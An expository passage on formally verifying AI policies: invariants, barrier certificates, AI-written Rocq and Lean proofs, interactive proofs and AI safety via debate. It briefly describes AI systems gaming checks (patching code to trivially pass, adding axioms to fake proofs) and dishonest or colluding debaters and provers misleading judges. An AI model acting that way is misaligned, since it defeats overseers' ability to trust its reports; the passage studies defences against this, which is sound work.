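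If outcomes missing from the model are rare, the policy still has a weaker guarantee. Suppose the chance of such an outcome is at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before. The chance that a run of T steps contains one is then at most Tε, and so is the chance of reaching a bad state. For ε = 1 in a million and T = 10,000, this bound is 1 percent. By the rule of three, supporting that value of ε takes about 3 million observed steps without a missing outcome. The bound fails against an adversary who knows about a missing outcome and can cause it.

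A shield can also raise an alarm when an outcome occurs that its model doesn't allow, but by then the robot may already be in a state with no safe action.

Errors in the definition of a bad state are harder to notice, because the system can behave exactly as specified and still do harm. In *Natural Synthesis*, Gemini translated English descriptions of the 57 tasks into formal specifications. On average, a tool proved about nine of the translations equivalent to the human-written specifications and about nine different. Some of the rest contained syntax errors, and the comparison timed out for nearly half of the 57. A different translation isn't always wrong, since English descriptions can be ambiguous, but a proof about the translated specification doesn't show which meaning the designer intended.

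## Certificates and interactive proofs of safety

A shield works because the robot starts in an unlisted state and no permitted action can take it to a listed one. The same reasoning can prove that a fixed policy is safe. The proof requires a set of states that includes the start state and no bad states. From any state in the set, the policy's action must lead only to states in the set, whatever the adversary does. Computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant. A run that starts in the set never leaves it, so the policy is safe for runs of any length.

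### A drone that always gets home

Suppose a drone has c units of charge and is h steps from home. Flying one step uses one unit, or two if the adversary sends a gust. The drone starts at home with a full charge of 100 units, and a state is bad if the drone is away from home with no charge left. Its policy is to fly one step further out if c is at least 2h + 4. Otherwise it flies one step back, or recharges fully if it is home.

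The set of all states that aren't bad is not an inductive invariant. It includes the state with 2 units of charge and 10 steps to go, from which a gust empties the battery. The drone never gets into that state, but the proof has to exclude it. A smaller set does this, namely the states with c ≥ 2h, in which the charge covers the flight home even with a gust at every step:

| Condition | Why it holds |
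|---|---|
| The set contains the start | 100 ≥ 2 × 0 |
| It contains no bad state | away from home, h ≥ 1, so c ≥ 2 |
| Flying out stays in the set | c was at least 2h + 4 and drops by at most 2, so it is still at least 2(h + 1) |
| Flying back stays in the set | c was at least 2h and drops by at most 2, so it is still at least 2(h − 1) |
| Recharging stays in the set | c = 100 and h = 0 |

If c and h were 60-bit numbers, there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁶ states, and the proof would be no longer.

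Every safe policy has an inductive invariant, namely the set of states its runs can reach. (If the policy has memory, a state includes the memory's contents.) But this set may have no short description, and even a short description can be hard to check.

### Checking a proposed invariant

Suppose circuits describe the environment, the policy and the proposed inductive invariant, which is a set of states. One state in the set and one adversary move that leads out of it are enough to refute the proposal, so checking it is in coNP. A small change to the always-wait construction shows that checking is also coNP-hard. The adversary now supplies all n bits of an assignment at every step. If the assignment satisfies the formula, a flag changes from 0 to 1 and the state becomes bad. The set "flag is 0" is then an inductive invariant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

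An invariant still helps a great deal, because the check covers one step instead of a whole run. In the earlier example, the formula for all 20 steps describes 300,000 gates, while a formula for one step describes only 15,000 gates, plus two copies of the circuit for the invariant. The gain is larger for exponentially long runs, where verification is PSPACE-complete without an invariant but checking a given invariant is in coNP.

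Some safe policies probably have no invariant that a small circuit can describe. If every safe policy had one, one could verify a policy over exponentially long runs by guessing the circuit and testing it against every state and every adversary move. This would put the verification problem, which is PSPACE-complete, in Σ2P.

### Safe policies without short certificates

A complete certificate consists of an invariant and a proof that it meets the conditions. Complete certificates, like safety proofs in any other format, can't be short for every safe policy unless NP equals coNP. For particular formats, mathematicians have proved limits without relying on an unproven assumption such as NP ≠ coNP.

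Most satisfiability solvers produce proofs that use the resolution rule, which combines "A or x" and "B or not x" into "A or B". Suppose the adversary wins if it can put n + 1 parcels into n lockers with no two in the same locker. A policy of waiting is safe because there are more parcels than lockers. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of this fact is exponentially long in n. A solver limited to resolution can therefore run out of time on a policy whose safety is obvious to a person. A proof format that allows counting has short proofs for this case, but nobody knows whether any format has short proofs for all cases.

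A long certificate can still be useful if a computer can check it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof of about 200 terabytes for a problem about Pythagorean triples, and a separate program confirmed it.

### Barrier functions

For physical systems, engineers often define the set as the states where some function B of the state is at most 0. B must be at most 0 at the start, greater than 0 in every bad state, and unable to rise above 0 while the policy is in control. For the drone, B = 2h − c meets these conditions. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced such functions, called barrier certificates, in 2004.

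A car is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes slow it by between 5 and 8 m/s², and the adversary picks the value at each moment. The policy brakes fully once the distance is no more than the worst-case stopping distance, v²/10. Let B = v²/10 − d. When the brakes slow the car by a, v²/10 shrinks at the rate va/5 and d shrinks at the rate v. B therefore changes at the rate v − va/5, which is never positive because a is at least 5. At 20 m/s, the car starts to brake 40 metres from the wall and stops in time.

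When nobody can derive such a formula, a second neural network can be trained to represent B. Training penalizes the network at sample states where B fails one of the conditions. A verifier then searches the whole region for violations, and any violating state it finds is added to the training data. The learned B is a certificate only once the verifier finds no violation anywhere in the region.

Testing a grid of sample states can replace the verifier if the conditions hold with some margin. Suppose they hold with a margin of 0.1 at every grid point, and the relevant quantities change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Then the conditions hold everywhere if every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. A region one unit wide needs 50 grid points along each axis, or about 16 billion points in total for 6 variables and about 10³⁴ for 20.

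### Proofs written by AI systems

Verification was long impractical for most software because the proofs took so much work to write. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) estimates that the operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Language models can now do much of this work, and nobody has to trust them, because proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean check every step of a proof with a small program, also called a kernel. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) forecasts that AI will make verification mainstream because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can then try again.

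Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem on a pipeline with four steps:

1. Take a fuzz harness, a short test program that developers wrote to feed random bytes to their library.
2. Compile the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that make it crash on any memory error.
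3. Combine the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem. It states that for every input under 64 MB, and for every response of the modelled operating system, the program ends normally.
4. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq for the kernel to check. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

Proving that a program can't crash is a verification problem in which the program is the policy and the adversary picks the input and the operating system's responses. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is infeasible. Claude proved the theorem for 239 harnesses, with about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a typical program and 180 million lines in total (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details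 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and some theorems remained unproved. It also uncovered hundreds of bugs, a few of which can be triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes. To stop Claude from rewriting programs so that they trivially couldn't crash, the developers penalized patches and audited them.

Each theorem covers only what its harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks. The library should cap each read at the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly caps it at the total length. The harness reads only once, so the pipeline can prove that it never crashes. But a client that has 64 bytes of data and asks for 40 bytes twice reads 16 bytes past the end.

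Their remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of library calls and runs any sequence the library's rules allow. In effect, this lets the adversary choose how to use the library. Proofs are harder with this harness because they must cover call sequences of any length, and they need invariants, such as "the reading position never exceeds the total length" in the corrected library. Lim and colleagues have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to AI provers.

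Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol in the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). These properties include forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if an attacker later steals a key. One AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of other agents wrote the proofs in Lean. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) give the figure as more than three million in the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust: the specifications and a formal model of the AArch64 processor.

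According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the project took four weeks and covered a small command-line program for one-to-one conversations, but not key generation. The proofs assume that the underlying cryptography is sound. The team also restored two historical bugs in test versions and obtained proofs that each violates a security theorem. This is good evidence that the theorems can catch real mistakes.

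Verification has become cheaper as a result. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes roughly 5,100 AI-written theorems about cryptographic code and estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, with wide variation. At that rate, verifying 10,000 lines would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

A Lean file can compile without proving the intended statement, for example because its author added the conclusion as an axiom. The proof-checking service in *AXLE* (2026) therefore rejects every axiom except three standard ones. A proof can also be valid but use the wrong specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) treats the AI agent as an unreliable producer of code and adds tests against established programs such as OpenSSL to catch faults that the proofs miss.

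### From code to learned policies

A correct program is usually correct for a reason. For example, the programmer checked a length before copying some data, and the proof states that reasoning in terms of the machine code. Training doesn't produce a comparable argument for a network, so a verifier has to find one by analyzing the weights, and there may be no short argument to find.

One could apply the same methods to the program that runs a language model. That program multiplies matrices, and a proof could show that it never crashes, whatever numbers the weight file contains. But because the theorem would hold for every set of weights, it couldn't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

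Code also runs in an environment that engineers designed and documented, yet even that environment is hard to describe. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for one program on the more common x86 processors. The proof assumes a specific processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up.

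OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, which gives an idea of the gap between a formal description and the real thing. An AI model wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. On 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter agreed with Python's standard one 99.95 percent of the time, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, all of them known edge cases. This comparison was possible because Python has a standard interpreter, but the open world in which a language-model agent acts has no reference version to test a description against.

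AI-written proofs are therefore more useful for the ordinary code around a learned policy, such as a shield or a sandbox.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

A checker reading a written certificate can't ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a checker that runs in polynomial time and can use random numbers. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. He built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

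Verification and synthesis are both in PSPACE, and so are their complements. A powerful but untrusted AI system could therefore convince a fast checker that a policy is safe or unsafe, or that a safe policy does or does not exist.

The protocol turns logical formulas into arithmetic, using 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The condition for a failing run becomes a polynomial P in the adversary's bits, which equals 1 on failing runs and 0 on all others. A policy is safe exactly when P sums to 0 over all settings of those bits. P can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, which lets the checker catch a lie.

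In the two-round game, the policy that plays 1 both times fails whenever y1 = 0, so P = 1 − y1. The sum over the four lists is 2. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is 0. All calculations use remainders after division by 101, a prime larger than the number of lists:

1. The checker asks for the sum over y2 alone, as a polynomial in y1. The true answer is 2 − 2y1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, which would expose the lie. The prover sends the constant 0 instead.
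2. The checker picks a random value for y1, say 37. The true polynomial gives 2 − 74, which is 29 after adding 101, while the prover's gives 0. The prover now has to defend the false claim that P(37, 0) + P(37, 1) = 0.
3. The checker asks for P(37, y2) as a polynomial in y2, and the prover again sends the constant 0.
4. The checker picks y2 = 5 and computes P(37, 5) itself. The result is 1 − 37, or 65, so the checker rejects the claim.

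These lies succeed only if the checker picks y1 = 1, where 2 − 2y1 is also 0, and the chance of that is 1 in 101. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a larger prime makes a successful lie less likely. For the policy of 10,000 gates with 160 adversary bits, the protocol takes about 300,000 rounds, one for each variable in the formula. With a 200-bit prime, a false claim has less than one chance in 10⁵⁰ of being accepted.

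For synthesis, the protocol replaces each quantifier with an arithmetic operation on a polynomial. For "for every y", it multiplies the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1. For "there is an x", it combines the values a at x = 0 and b at x = 1 into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The final value is 1 if a safe policy exists and 0 otherwise. Each operation can double the degree in the other variables, so the polynomials would soon be too long to send. Alexander Shen's version of the protocol keeps them short by replacing powers such as x² and x³ with x, which doesn't change the polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1.

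Interactive proofs avoid the limit on short certificates because the prover has to answer before it sees the next random number. A recording of the conversation is not proof to anyone else, because someone who knew the random numbers in advance could have forged it by preparing false answers to match them.

The main obstacle is the honest prover's workload. In the 160-bit example, the obvious way to compute the answers is to sum P over 2¹⁶⁰ lists. All known protocols of this kind for coNP-complete problems require the prover to count satisfying assignments, which is probably harder than deciding whether there are any. An AI system that has found an elegant argument for a policy's safety could write it as an ordinary proof but might be unable to act as the honest prover.

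The prover's task is feasible when the computation itself is feasible. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how a prover can carry out a long, highly parallel calculation and convince a much faster checker that the result is correct, with not much more work than the calculation itself takes. Such a proof can confirm a network's output on one input, but safety depends on its outputs on all inputs.

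### Debate between two provers

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers in short, alternating statements, and a judge picks the winner. With perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE without using algebra or random numbers. If a single system presents evidence and the judge asks nothing, the judge can settle only questions in NP.

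In synthesis, a debate over whether a safe policy exists can be the game itself. The debater who argues that one exists plays the agent, the opponent plays the adversary, and the judge replays the one run they produce. In a debate about a given policy, the debater who calls it unsafe presents a failing run. If both debaters play perfectly, the correct side wins.

An unsafe policy passes if the opponent can't find a run where the policy fails, or if the two systems collude. The single-prover protocol doesn't have this weakness, because the checker catches lies without help.

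Irving and colleagues tested the idea with a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters who saw the whole image chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories that only the debating language models could read. They were right 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent without help. These results are encouraging, but the judges in both tasks could rely on genuine pixels or verified quotations. Claims about everything a policy might do are much harder to support with such evidence.

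Later versions of debate try to reduce what the honest side must be able to do. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In its basic form, one debater writes out a long calculation, and the judge checks a step chosen by the opponent. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more. However, the method covers only questions that a calculation of polynomial length can answer, possibly with some human judgements along the way, so it does not cover verification in general unless P equals NP.

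Beth Barnes and Christiano described a further problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can present an argument of 1,000 steps that contains a mistake neither side can locate. The opponent may know the conclusion is false, but it has only one chance in 1,000 of finding the mistake by challenging a random step. In a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the opponent assigns a probability to each step, and it can win without finding the mistake as long as the other side can't tell which probabilities are wrong. This guarantee requires arguments whose conclusions aren't sensitive to tiny changes in those probabilities.

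All these protocols end with a check that somebody has to be able to carry out. In an interactive proof, the checker evaluates a polynomial built from the exact circuits for the policy, the environment and the bad states, so it can't start without them. In a debate, a person can replace some of these circuits, for example by judging whether an email is misleading. The theorem then assumes that the person judges correctly, but debaters who train to win have an incentive to find cases where people don't. The judge also can't replay what the email's readers would have done next, so if the debaters disagree about that, the judge needs a model of the readers to decide who is right.
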